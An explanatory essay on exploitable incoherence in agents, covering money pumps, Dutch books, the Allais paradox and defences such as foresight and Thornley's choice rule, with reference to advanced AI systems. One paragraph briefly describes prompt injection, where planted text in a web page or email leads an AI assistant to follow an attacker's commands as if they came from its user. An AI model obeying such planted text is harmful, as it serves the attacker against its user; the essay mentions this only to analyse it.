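# Exploitable incoherence in advanced AI agents: how an outsider could use a predictable flaw to steer an agent away from what it prefers

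## What does it mean to exploit an agent's incoherence?

An agent is exploitably incoherent when its preferences or beliefs conflict in a way that an outsider who knows about the conflict can use against it. The outsider arranges a series of offers, each of which the agent accepts willingly, that together leave it worse off by its own standards. Economists and philosophers have studied such flaws for about a century, mostly to work out what rational choice requires. AI safety researchers took them up because, if an advanced AI system had such a flaw, somebody could use it to push the system away from whatever it was trying to do.

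### Agents, preferences and coherence

An agent here is any system whose choices people can describe with preferences and beliefs. Shoppers, company boards and programs that book flights are all agents. Preferences rank the things that might happen, and beliefs give each of them a probability.

Take someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose she values a dry walk with her hands free at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 7, and a soaking at 0. If she thinks rain is 80% likely, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 to her, and taking it is worth 7, so she takes it. If she thinks rain is only 20% likely, leaving it is worth 8, and she leaves it. Each of these figures is an expected utility: the value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up. In symbols, for an act *a*,

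EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s* (rain, no rain), Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in that state, and U(*s*, *a*) is how much the agent values what happens if it does *a* in that state. Utility is not money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails gains £3 on average, but someone whose last £4 is the bus fare home may have good reason to turn it down.

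*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) treats expected utility as a description of behaviour. An agent counts as maximising it if it chooses *as if* it were doing the sums, so the walker doesn't need a table of numbers in her head. Mathematicians have proved that this holds for any agent whose preferences between "prospects", meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, obey four rules, or axioms.

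- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
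- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

Completeness is the easiest axiom to misread, because being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between a career in law and a career in music would choose whichever came with an extra £10, but someone who cannot compare the two might still be unable to choose.

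An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit together well enough for an observer to describe it as maximising expected utility. It is incoherent if any of its preferences or beliefs conflict in a way that rules out that description. For example, a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance and rain with wind a 40% chance is incoherent, because rain with wind can't be more likely than rain. A coherent agent can still be wrong about nearly everything, as long as its errors are consistent with one another.

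### What counts as exploitation

An agent makes a dominated choice when it picks an option that is worse than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and better in none. According to *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (Thornley, 2023), if the agent loses something it values and another party gains from that loss, the other party has exploited it. A money pump exploits an agent through a series of trades, and a Dutch book does so through a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

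The damage can take three forms. The agent may lose resources, ending up where it began but with less money. It may end up with an outcome it ranks below one it could have kept. Or it may get what it would have gotten anyway, but spend extra money, time or effort to get it.

An agent can hurt itself in any of these ways without an exploiter. Bales notes that a run of bad choices can happen simply because events present choices in an unlucky order. An exploiter picks the order on purpose. This affects how much harm a flaw does, because a conflict that ordinary life would expose once in a decade may come up every minute when an exploiter chooses the offers.

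Most of the ways people take advantage of one another do not work like this. Bales lists employers who rely on economic power, fraudsters who supply false information, investors who understand the stock market better than the people they trade with, and states that threaten to invade. Each of these works on an agent with perfectly orderly preferences. If a liar convinces the umbrella carrier that the sky is clear, she will maximise expected utility based on a false belief and get wet. A threat changes the consequences of refusing, so giving in may be the best option left. A bribe gives the agent something it wants more than what it hands over, so the agent gains, though its employer may not.

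An attacker can plant text in a web page or an email that leads an AI assistant to carry out the attacker's commands as though they came from its user. A fully coherent assistant would do the same if it could not tell the attacker's commands from the user's, because it aims to serve the user.

A rough test separates these methods from exploitation in the narrow sense. If every offer were described truthfully and no threats were made, would an agent with the same information, but with preferences and beliefs that fit together, still accept the whole series of offers and reach the same bad end? If so, incoherence is not the cause. Real schemes can mix the methods, since a salesman who has found a customer's inconsistency can also lie to him. Coherence therefore gives an agent only limited protection. Bales points out that an exploiter who meets an agent without inconsistencies can switch to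 another method.

### Where the question comes from

This discussion began with *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, which was a website of explanatory articles. Bales dates the page to 2015 and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's main claim is that strong enough optimisation will eliminate any large incoherence that humans could predict in advance. Optimisation here means the removal of wasteful behaviour by designers, training, selection and the agent itself.

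He allows that an advanced agent might keep a predictable inconsistency that does it no harm and so isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing to remove. But he adds that nobody could use such an inconsistency to bring about a final outcome "less than maximally preferred by the agent", including any outcome in which the agent spends resources it would not otherwise have spent.

Yudkowsky allows that an advanced agent may have flaws that people can predict but cannot use, and flaws that leave the agent worse off but that no human could predict. His argument, if it works, rules out exploitable flaws, which people can predict and which do leave the agent worse off.

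Whether the passage is true depends on what "damaging" means. If a flaw is damaging whenever some possible offer, even one from a clever enemy, could turn it into a loss for the agent, then the passage is true almost by definition, because nobody can exploit a flaw that no offer can turn into a loss. If a flaw is damaging only when it has already harmed the agent, the conclusion does not follow. Bales gives the reason, though to make a different point, when he says that an agent gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. To exploit an agent, someone has to know about its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means. An agent with inconsistent preferences about a rare mineral is safe from everyone who has none to trade, so its flaw could do no harm for years and then lead to large losses once a mine owner learns of it.

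### Worse off by whose standard?

The phrase "maximally preferred" is awkward because an agent whose preferences run in a circle has no maximally preferred outcome, at least among the things in the circle. Yudkowsky's example on the Arbital page is a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for each taxi ride. After three rides the traveller is back in Berkeley and has spent $150. Each ride was worth the fare by the traveller's own ranking, even though the whole trip looks like an obvious waste. If the preferences themselves conflict, it is unclear which of them we should use to judge whether the trip was a loss.

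The usual answer is that the traveller ends up in the same city with $150 less. If they consistently prefer more money to less, or consistently want something that money buys, they are worse off than when they started, whichever city is best. Yudkowsky explicitly assumes such a preference. In a later essay, *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019), he points out that the argument does not settle which place a sensible traveller should like most. Three options can be strictly ranked in six ways, and a traveller who held any of these rankings would avoid paying to go round in a circle.

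AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives an example in which losing money means losing something the agent wants. The agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and prefers any fruit to nothing. It pays a little for each swap and ends up with the fruit it started with. Since money also buys fruit, the agent has in effect given up fruit it wanted and got nothing in return. The lost resource need not be money, and Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also counts the time spent on the swaps as a loss.

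This works well for loops, but it helps less when the agent ends up somewhere new. Suppose the traveller prefers Berkeley to San Jose, San Jose to San Francisco, and San Francisco to Berkeley. An outsider moves the traveller from Berkeley to San Francisco and then to San Jose, free of charge. The traveller's direct comparison of Berkeley and San Jose makes this a loss, but the other two preferences together imply that it is a gain. Steering an agent here means using offers it accepts to move it to an outcome that it ranks below one it could have kept. That has a clear meaning only where the agent's ranking of those two outcomes doesn't conflict with its other preferences.

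The traveller could conclude that losing $150 in the loop was good, since the loss is equivalent to three changes of city that the traveller welcomed. AI Impacts lists this as something an incoherent entity might actually infer, in which case the prospect of loss would give it no motive to reform. Calling the loop harmful because it loses resources means putting one consistent preference above several inconsistent ones. That seems reasonable when the preference for money shows up in thousands of the agent's other decisions and the circle shows up in three, but it is a judgement about the agent that doesn't follow from the axioms.

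### The objection that every behaviour maximises something

A more general objection threatens the whole idea of loss. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Bales gives a case that looks like a clear violation of transitivity. An agent starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap that for a carrot, and a penny to get an apple back. But perhaps it wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and thought each worth a penny. In that case, every trade gave the agent what it wanted at a price it was willing to pay.

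Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's main author, gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back at the start with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited the customer, who wanted to spend some time in Paris. Grace is answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had used this objection to argue that we can infer nothing from coherence alone about how an advanced AI would behave. Bales accepts that much, concluding that if the utility function can be anything, learning that a system maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour. So a series of trades alone can't prove that anyone has exploited the agent who made them.

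Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not on its behaviour alone. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, agrees to upgrade to $7 a week for added morning classes, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded to get. An observer could defend these choices by supposing, for example, that the program enjoys talking to sales software. But suppose the program actually wants the user to have a membership, wants it to be a better one and wants to save money, and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it has wasted money by its own standards, even if an observer could explain its choices another way.

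The phrase "actually has" is a problem because, as Grace admits, it is not obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference. Her best suggestion is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That is vague, but it suggests a usable check, which is to look at choices other than the ones in dispute. We can offer the agent the whole course of events beforehand as a single choice. The tourist, offered "Paris and home again, minus the fares" or "stay at home with the money", takes Paris. The taxi passenger, offered "Berkeley now and Berkeley later, minus $150" or "Berkeley, and keep the $150", presumably keeps the money, in which case the three rides count as a loss. The check can fail, since an agent in conflict with itself may answer differently when someone rewords the question. But it does distinguish these two cases, which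 the record of payments alone cannot do.

Exploiting an agent's incoherence requires several assumptions about the agent. It must have preferences that its own choices could frustrate; AI Impacts notes that the coherence arguments don't apply to an entity without them. It must treat slightly different outcomes as the same, such as getting an apple now and getting one in two minutes. It must want some resource, or rank some pair of outcomes, in a way that the conflict in its preferences does not affect. Its beliefs must also be roughly sane, because a passenger who is convinced that the third taxi ride cures cancer has good reason to pay for it. Bales regards the need for such assumptions as a real drawback. Predicting the behaviour of advanced AI would take substantive knowledge of what these systems want as well as mathematics, and that knowledge is hard to get.

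An AI that acts on somebody's behalf can also be judged by that person's preferences, and the verdict can differ from the one based on its own. Grace mentions an agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. Its preferences don't conflict, so nobody can exploit it in the sense defined here. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 on a Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better, and a seller who knows about Tuesdays can profit from the difference between their valuations. The owner would call that exploitation, even though the price was fair by the agent's own standard.

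## How does an outsider turn inconsistent preferences into a loss?

After paying $150 to go round in a circle, the taxi passenger is back in Berkeley with the same preferences, so a fourth ride looks as attractive as the first. An exploiter can therefore keep collecting fares until the passenger runs out of money or stops accepting rides.

### Earlier versions of the loop

Arbital credits the argument to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was trying to build self-improving software. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes someone who drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, which wastes time and energy but earns nobody a profit. His talk the following year, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), moves the loop to Memphis, New York and Chicago, and adds that adversaries have a reason to look for such irrationalities and take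 money from whoever has them.

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S., whose department head can make him a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full professor to associate, and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. The department head offers to raise him from assistant to associate for $25, and Mr. S. pays. He pays another $25 to become a full professor. The department head then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor and offers to arrange that too, which would return him to the job he started with after he has already paid $50. The three philosophers credit Norman Dalkey of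 the Rand Corporation with inspiring the example.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that the example of Mr. S. was meant to prove that he would end up paying for something he could have kept for free. Its main point was that Mr. S. cannot make a rational choice, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another one. Gustafsson's own version does end in such a loss. A dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract changes, after which the professor has the original offer again and is $60 poorer.

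Mr. S.'s story, unlike the taxi passenger's, explains how a sensible person could come to have such preferences. He cares about two things, and he ignores small differences in salary until they add up to a large one. Gustafsson gives another example, about sugar in coffee. Someone can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each of those comparisons they prefer the cup with less sugar to keep their intake down. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so they prefer three to one. They have a decent reason for each preference, but the three preferences form a cycle.

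### The Allais switch

An agent can rank every city and every job in a sensible order and still conflict with itself about chances. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Arbital uses a simplified version with two pairs of gambles:

- Gamble 1A pays $1 million for certain. Gamble 1B pays $5 million with a 90% chance and nothing with a 10% chance.
- Gamble 2A pays $1 million with a 10% chance. Gamble 2B pays $5 million with a 9% chance. Otherwise they pay nothing.

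Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. Gustafsson explains a similar pattern by saying that people don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have a sure million, but when both gambles carry that risk, they choose the bigger prize.

But each option in the second pair is a 10% chance of playing the corresponding option in the first. A 10% chance of getting 1A is a 10% chance of $1 million, which is 2A. A 10% chance of getting 1B is a 9% chance of $5 million (10% × 90%), which is 2B. The independence axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers 1A to 1B to prefer 2A to 2B.

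No set of utilities fits both of the popular choices. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0. Choosing 1A over 1B then means that

U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

and choosing 2B over 2A means that 0.09 × U($5 million) > 0.1 × U($1 million). Multiplying both sides of that by ten gives

0.9 × U($5 million) > U($1 million)

which contradicts the first line.

To turn the contradiction into a loss, the exploiter uses two ten-sided dice, one for the tens digit and one for the units, to generate a number from 00 to 99. The second pair of gambles pays as follows.

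| Dice | 2A pays | 2B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 00 to 89 | nothing | nothing |
| 90 | $1 million | nothing |
| 91 to 99 | $1 million | $5 million |

A switch determines which gamble the agent will get, and the switch starts at A. The agent prefers 2B, so it pays one cent to move the switch to B. The exploiter then rolls the tens die. Nine times out of ten it doesn't show a 9, so neither gamble pays anything and the agent has lost a cent. If it does show a 9, the agent will get $1 million with the switch at A, whatever the second die shows. With the switch at B, it will get $5 million unless the second die shows a 0. This is the choice between 1A and 1B, and the agent prefers 1A, so it pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

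An agent that left the switch alone would have won the same prizes and kept its money. Using the switch costs one cent if the first die doesn't come up 9 and two cents if it does, so the agent loses in every case, by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 cents on average. The agent did learn something from the first roll, but it had no reason to change its mind, because it already knew that the switch would matter only if the die showed a 9 and could have worked out beforehand what it would want in that case.

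These losses are tiny compared with the prizes, so the scheme is risky for an exploiter who also has to pay the winnings. The average payout is $100,000 with the switch at A and $450,000 with the switch at B. The exploiter takes on that extra $350,000 for one cent, trusting that the agent will pay to switch back if the first die shows a 9. If the agent unexpectedly leaves the switch at B at that point, the exploiter has a 90% chance of owing $5 million. The scheme makes commercial sense only if somebody else pays the prizes or the exploiter is extremely sure of the agent's second choice.

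### Bets that lose whatever happens

Conflicting beliefs can also produce a sure loss, as Frank Ramsey pointed out in an essay he wrote in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has a short example. An agent assigns a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial. It will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is false. A bookmaker sells it both bets. Exactly one pays out, so the agent gets back $1 for its $1.02 and loses two cents.

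If the two probabilities added up to less than one, the bookmaker would buy the bets instead of selling them. An agent that gives both the claim and its denial a probability of 0.49 will sell the two bets for a total of 98 cents, and is then certain to pay out $1. In general, an agent with probabilities *p* and *q* for a claim and its denial will lose *S* × |*p* + *q* − 1| on bets with a stake of *S*. The bookmaker can increase the loss by raising the stake, without repeating the bets.

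The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells out that the argument assumes the agent will take either side of a bet at the odds its beliefs imply. This is a strong assumption. If the agent required a one-cent advantage on each bet, it would pay 50 cents for each of the two in the example, get its dollar back and lose nothing, even though its beliefs would be as inconsistent as before.

### What a round costs and what it earns

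Suppose a loop of preferences has *n* steps, and the agent pays a premium eᵢ at step *i* to move to the option it likes better. If it goes round the loop *k* times, its total loss is

L = k × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

For the taxi passenger, ten rounds cost $1,500.

An agent might try to avoid the loss by refusing to pay for any exchange. Gustafsson answers that an agent that really prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some price, perhaps a tiny one, that it would pay. In the standard form of the argument, the exploiter charges for only the last of the three trades. If the agent's margin is smaller than the smallest coin, the exploiter can ask it to accept a small chance of having to pay the coin.

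The exploiter's profit is usually smaller than the agent's loss, because making the offers costs something. If one round of offers costs *c*, and finding out about the agent's preferences cost *F* to begin with, then *k* rounds earn the exploiter

k × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ − c) − F

A taxi driver who spends $45 in fuel and time on each of three rides keeps only $15 of the passenger's $150, while the department head, who only has to change a line in a contract, keeps nearly everything. If the premiums from each round exceed the cost of that round, the exploiter can recover the cost of finding the flaw with enough repetition. If they fall short, each extra round adds to the exploiter's loss.

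How big a flaw has to be to be worth exploiting depends heavily on how much each offer costs to make. No human con artist would bother with a premium of a hundredth of a cent per round. But a program that could complete a million rounds a day, at a cost of a thousandth of a cent each, would clear $90 a day.

The formula also assumes that the premiums stay the same from round to round, but they can't do so forever. A passenger with $40 left cannot pay a $50 fare, and may start to care more about money than about San Francisco well before then.

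### What the exploiter needs

An exploiter needs to know the agent's preferences, control which options the agent is offered and in what order, and have the goods to trade. The agent must also keep trading.

An outsider needs to know specifically how the agent's preferences are inconsistent. The department head has to know which three jobs make up the loop and which way it runs, because Mr. S. will turn down any offer that goes the wrong way. He also needs a rough idea of how strong each preference is, because too high a fee will end the scheme.

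In some cases the exploiter has to know how the agent will change its mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which the agent's beliefs are consistent at the start. The agent gives a claim T a probability of 1/5, and thinks another claim, S, would have a probability of 1/2 if T were true. But if it learns that T is true, it will give S a probability of 6/10 instead. A bookmaker who knows this pays the agent 50 cents for a promise to pay $1 if S is true, with the deal cancelled and the 50 cents returned if T is false. If T turns out to be true, the bookmaker sells the agent a $1 bet on S for 60 cents. The two bets on S cancel out, leaving the agent ten cents down. To profit even if T is false, the bookmaker also sells the agent, at the start, a bet that costs two cents and pays ten cents if T is true. The agent then loses exactly two cents whatever happens. If the bookmaker is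 wrong about how the agent will react to learning T, the scheme could fail.

Philosophers who use money pumps to argue about rationality don't allow the exploiter to know more than the agent. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. A real exploiter has no reason to follow this rule. The department head, for example, doesn't mention the third offer until Mr. S. has paid for the second. This still exploits an incoherence, because someone who ranked the three jobs consistently and knew no more than Mr. S. would have refused at least one of the offers.

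How much the order or timing of offers matters depends on the flaw. In the taxi loop, the order hardly matters. Suppose a driver in each city offers rides to the other two at random. In Berkeley the traveller refuses San Jose and accepts San Francisco, and the same pattern holds in the other two cities, so the traveller still goes round the loop, only more slowly. In the Allais case, timing is crucial because the second offer has to come after the first roll and before the second. Someone who could only make offers before either roll would get just one cent.

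The exploiter needs few goods to run a loop. If the loop has three items and the agent holds the first, the exploiter starts with the other two. The exploiter trades the second item for the first, then the third for the second, and finally the first for the third. The exploiter now has the same two items as at the start, plus the fees, and can begin again.

The last requirement depends most on the agent. Gustafsson calls an agent myopic if it assesses each choice as though it were the only one it would ever make, and all the loops so far rely on myopia. An agent that looked ahead, or remembered where it had been, might stop partway through. Whether that protects it depends on the kind of inconsistency. How an early stop affects the exploiter also varies. The department head keeps the $25 he already has, while the bookmaker who bought a bet on S and can't sell it back has an open gamble instead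 of a sure profit.

### From draining to steering

An exploiter may care less about the agent's money than about which option the agent ends up with. Davidson and his colleagues mention such a case while defending the rule that indifference should be transitive. Someone who considers each item in a long series just as good as the next, but the first better than the last, will exchange the first for the last through a "series of equal swaps".

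A woman who likes her coffee unsweetened is offered a hundred cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. She can't taste the difference between any two neighbouring cups, so she doesn't mind swapping one for the next. After 99 swaps, she has a very sweet cup that she would never have accepted in exchange for the first.

Her loss is clearer than that of a traveller with circular preferences, because she has no preference for the last cup over the first. At most, the chain of swaps could show that the two cups are equally good, and she can taste that they aren't.

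The exploiter has collected no premiums here. If having the agent at the final outcome is worth *V* to the exploiter, the scheme is profitable whenever *V* exceeds the cost of the offers. The exploiter can even pay the agent to move. A cent per swap would give the coffee drinker a reason to accept each new cup, and she would finish with 99 cents and the syrup. An exploiter who wants a particular result badly enough could therefore find it worthwhile to use a flaw that is too small to be worth exploiting for money.

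### An apple worth both $1 and $2

Katja Grace has an example that combines draining with steering. An agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is therefore willing to sell an apple for $1 and buy one for $2. If it does both, it has as many apples as before and one dollar less. An indifferent agent might not bother to trade, so the exploiter can instead buy the apple for $1.01 and sell it back for $1.99. Each trade is then a small gain by one of the agent's valuations, and the agent loses 98 cents a round.

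The exploiter can use the same two prices to take apples instead of money. Suppose the agent has four apples and no money. It sells all four for $4, then spends the $4 on two apples. It has lost two apples and received nothing in return, although it found each trade acceptable.

In general, if the agent sells *m* apples at $1 and buys *n* apples at $2, its stock of apples changes by *n* − *m* and its money changes by *m* − 2*n* dollars. To change its apples by *a* and its money by *d*, the exploiter needs

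n = −(a + d) and m = −(2a + d)

A negative number means the trades go in the opposite direction, so the agent sells at $2 or buys at $1. Taking away two apples requires *a* = −2 and *d* = 0, which gives *n* = 2 and *m* = 4, as in the example. Giving the agent one free apple requires *n* = −1 and *m* = −2, meaning it buys two apples at $1 and sells one at $2. Every whole-number combination of apples and dollars has a solution. The agent accepts trades that make it rich as readily as trades that ruin it, so whoever chooses the trades determines the outcome.

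Grace describes this with a graph that has apples on one axis and money on the other. The combinations that an agent considers equally good form a line. A consistent agent's lines never cross, and trading along one never leads to a better or worse line. The inconsistent agent has two sets of lines with different slopes, which do cross, so it can reach any point on the graph by trading along a line from one set and then a line from the other.

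The problem can spread to goods the agent has no conflicting opinions about. If it thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, the loaf is worth two apples when it values an apple at $1 and one apple when it values an apple at $2. Grace suggests that an agent with a single such inconsistency might be implicitly indifferent between everything, just as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. But Grace is unsure whether this applies to every incoherent agent, since some inconsistencies might affect only some preferences. People who are slightly incoherent don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything.

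An agent can accept a series of small trades even if it would refuse their combined result in a single step. If someone asked an agent with four apples to give up two for nothing, it would presumably refuse. The exploiter gets the apples by splitting the request into separate sales and purchases, and never proposes the whole exchange.

To do this, the exploiter must be able to trade in any order and direction. If the agent always sold at $2 and bought at $1, it would never lose. Many people have two values for the same thing in this harmless way, asking more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The exploiter needs the low value to apply when the agent sells and the high one when it buys, and must also keep other traders away. If a shop next door sells apples for $1.50, the agent has no reason to buy from the exploiter at $1.99, and its loss per round falls by about half.

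The example also assumes that the agent will trade any quantity. With whole apples and no credit, the exploiter can't take everything from the agent that started with four. Its four apples become two, the two become one, and it sells the last one for $1, which isn't enough to buy another at $2. Half-apples or a loan would let the exploiter continue. A real agent's valuations would probably also change as it trades, since its last apple might be worth more to it than its fourth. If the two valuations agree once the agent is down to two apples, the exploiter can't steer it past that point.

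Finally, the agent must have no memory or ignore what it remembers. An agent that recalls selling an apple for $1 a minute ago may well refuse to pay $2 to get it back, which would prevent the repeated loss of $1 per round. A single trade can still harm the agent if the exploiter wanted the apple rather than the dollar.

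## Which inconsistencies can be exploited, and which are harmless?

The taxi passenger and Mr. S. both lose money because they judge each offer on its own. An agent can try to protect itself by looking ahead, remembering what it has given up or sticking to a plan. How much these strategies help depends on which of the four axioms its preferences violate.

### Transitivity

Preferences that form a cycle are the easiest violation to exploit, but Gustafsson describes others that involve ties. For example, someone might prefer A to B and B to C, yet be indifferent between A and C. An exploiter can charge this person to move from C to B and from B to A, but the person has no reason to pay to move from A back to C, so the cycle stops at A.

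The exploiter can restart the cycle by giving back some of the money it has taken. A commenter on Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* worked through this case. The agent starts with C, pays $1 to swap it for B, then pays another $1 to swap B for A. The exploiter then offers the agent $1 to swap A for C. The agent likes A and C equally, so it prefers C plus $1 to A and accepts. The agent now has C again, and the exploiter has gained $1.

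That swap works only if a dollar is enough to turn indifference into a preference. Gustafsson mentions someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and who would still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1, even though they prefer the free Boston trip to the $1 one. These preferences aren't transitive either. But a small payment doesn't settle which city this traveller chooses, so an exploiter can't rely on predicting the choice. In practice, this kind of indifference works like an inability to compare the two trips, which would be a failure of completeness.

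### Looking ahead

Suppose the taxi driver announces that he will offer three rides at $50 each, from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, and that he will leave as soon as the passenger refuses one. The passenger can reason backwards from the last ride, which economists call backward induction. In San Jose they would pay to go on to Berkeley, so taking the second ride means ending up in Berkeley having spent $150. They would rather stay in San Francisco having spent $50. So they take the first ride and refuse the second, paying only once and ending up in a city they prefer to Berkeley.

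If the driver announces four rides, the passenger refuses the first, because they work backwards again and see that they would end up in San Jose, which they like less than Berkeley.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) found that a persistent exploiter can get around this defence. The exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. The agent knows it will accept whatever offer comes last, and reasoning backwards from there leads it to accept all three trades. This scheme works only if the agent trusts itself to act rationally in situations it could reach only by acting irrationally. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) designed a scheme that doesn't need this assumption. In the taxi example, the passenger is in Berkeley and the driver proposes three deals in turn, stopping if the passenger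 accepts one.

1. Pay $50 and stay in Berkeley.
2. Ride to San Jose for free.
3. Ride to San Francisco for free.

If the San Francisco deal came up, the passenger would take it, because they prefer San Francisco to Berkeley. They know this, so they would take the earlier San Jose deal, because they prefer San Jose to San Francisco. If they refuse to pay, they will therefore end up in San Jose, and they would rather pay $50 to be in Berkeley. So they pay to stay in Berkeley, although they could have stayed for free by refusing all three offers.

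A short-sighted passenger does better here. They refuse to give away $50 for nothing, refuse San Jose because they prefer Berkeley, and then ride to San Francisco for free. An exploiter therefore has to know whether an agent looks ahead, since the upfront payment works on agents that do and the original loop works on those that don't.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the scheme to a million dollars by using about 100 million deals, each a cent cheaper than the one before. An agent that reasons backward from the last deal accepts the first at $1,000,000.02, so the exploiter only has to make one offer. But the scheme works only if the agent believes that the other deals would follow and its ranking stays the same however much it has spent, and a real exploiter would struggle to arrange either condition.

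In *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, a reader asks why anyone finds arguments with such unrealistic assumptions convincing. Gustafsson's answer is that a set of preferences is irrational if it would lead to trouble in even one possible situation. He explicitly does not claim that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. To judge whether a real agent could be exploited, we also need to know what it would remember.

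A passenger who remembers starting in Berkeley can refuse any ride that would take them back there with less money. In the original loop, this stops the driver after two fares, but it leaves the passenger $100 poorer and in San Jose, which they like less than Berkeley. Memory doesn't help with the upfront payment, because nothing has happened yet at that point.

### Completeness

Thornley's post is mainly about agents with gaps in their ranking, meaning pairs of options they cannot compare. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar bill to the egg may not settle the choice, as with the careers in law and music.

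The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), but ranks neither against the album (B). An exploiter offers the agent B in exchange for A, and the agent may well accept. The exploiter then offers A-minus in exchange for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

However, the agent doesn't have to make either swap. If it decides each time by tossing a coin, it makes both swaps only a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time, it stops with the album, and the exploiter has traded an album for an egg and a dollar. For this reason, Gustafsson considers such schemes an implausible way to make money.

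Thornley's defence is a rule that forbids the agent to choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Swapping A for B, the album, counts as turning down A, so the agent must then refuse A-minus, which it ranks below A, and keep the album. This doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because it had no preference between the album and A-minus.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme for exploiting agents with gaps, which relies on their caution. Suppose the agent holds the egg and some cash, and the exploiter offers it four deals, one after another. As before, the offers stop once the agent accepts one, and if it refuses all four, it keeps what it has.

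1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent can't rank the two results of the fourth deal, so it might accept or refuse. If it refuses the free swap, it risks paying $1 for the album later, with no prospect of anything it likes better, so a cautious agent would take the swap. The second deal is then a choice between paying $2 to keep the egg and ending up with the album, and the agent could go either way. Refusing the first deal therefore risks paying $2 instead of $1, so the agent pays $1 to keep an egg it already had.

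Thornley's rule prevents this too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg can't later pay $2 for it, and one that has refused the album for free can't later pay for it. So the agent can safely refuse the first deal, and it ends up with the egg or the album and all of its cash. Gustafsson considers a very similar policy and accepts that his argument would fail if reason required agents to follow it. But he sees nothing irrational in dropping the policy at the last deal, when the earlier offers are no longer available. He may be right, but an agent that follows the rule keeps its money whether or not reason requires it to follow the rule.

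Thornley assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades are coming, though he later said he had become less convinced that this is reasonable when predicting what advanced AI will do. One commenter described how the rule could fail without that knowledge. Suppose the agent turns down the egg with a dollar, and then the album with a dollar, in favour of a painting. If it later has to choose between the egg alone and the album alone, the rule forbids both.

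An exploiter who only makes offers can't create this situation, though, because the agent can always refuse and keep the painting. As long as its strict preferences are transitive, an agent that follows the rule never holds anything worse than what it has turned down, so the rule always allows it to keep what it has. The situation arises only if somebody takes the painting away, and theft can harm a coherent agent too. If the agent faces only offers, it has to remember what it has turned down but doesn't need to predict what it will be offered next.

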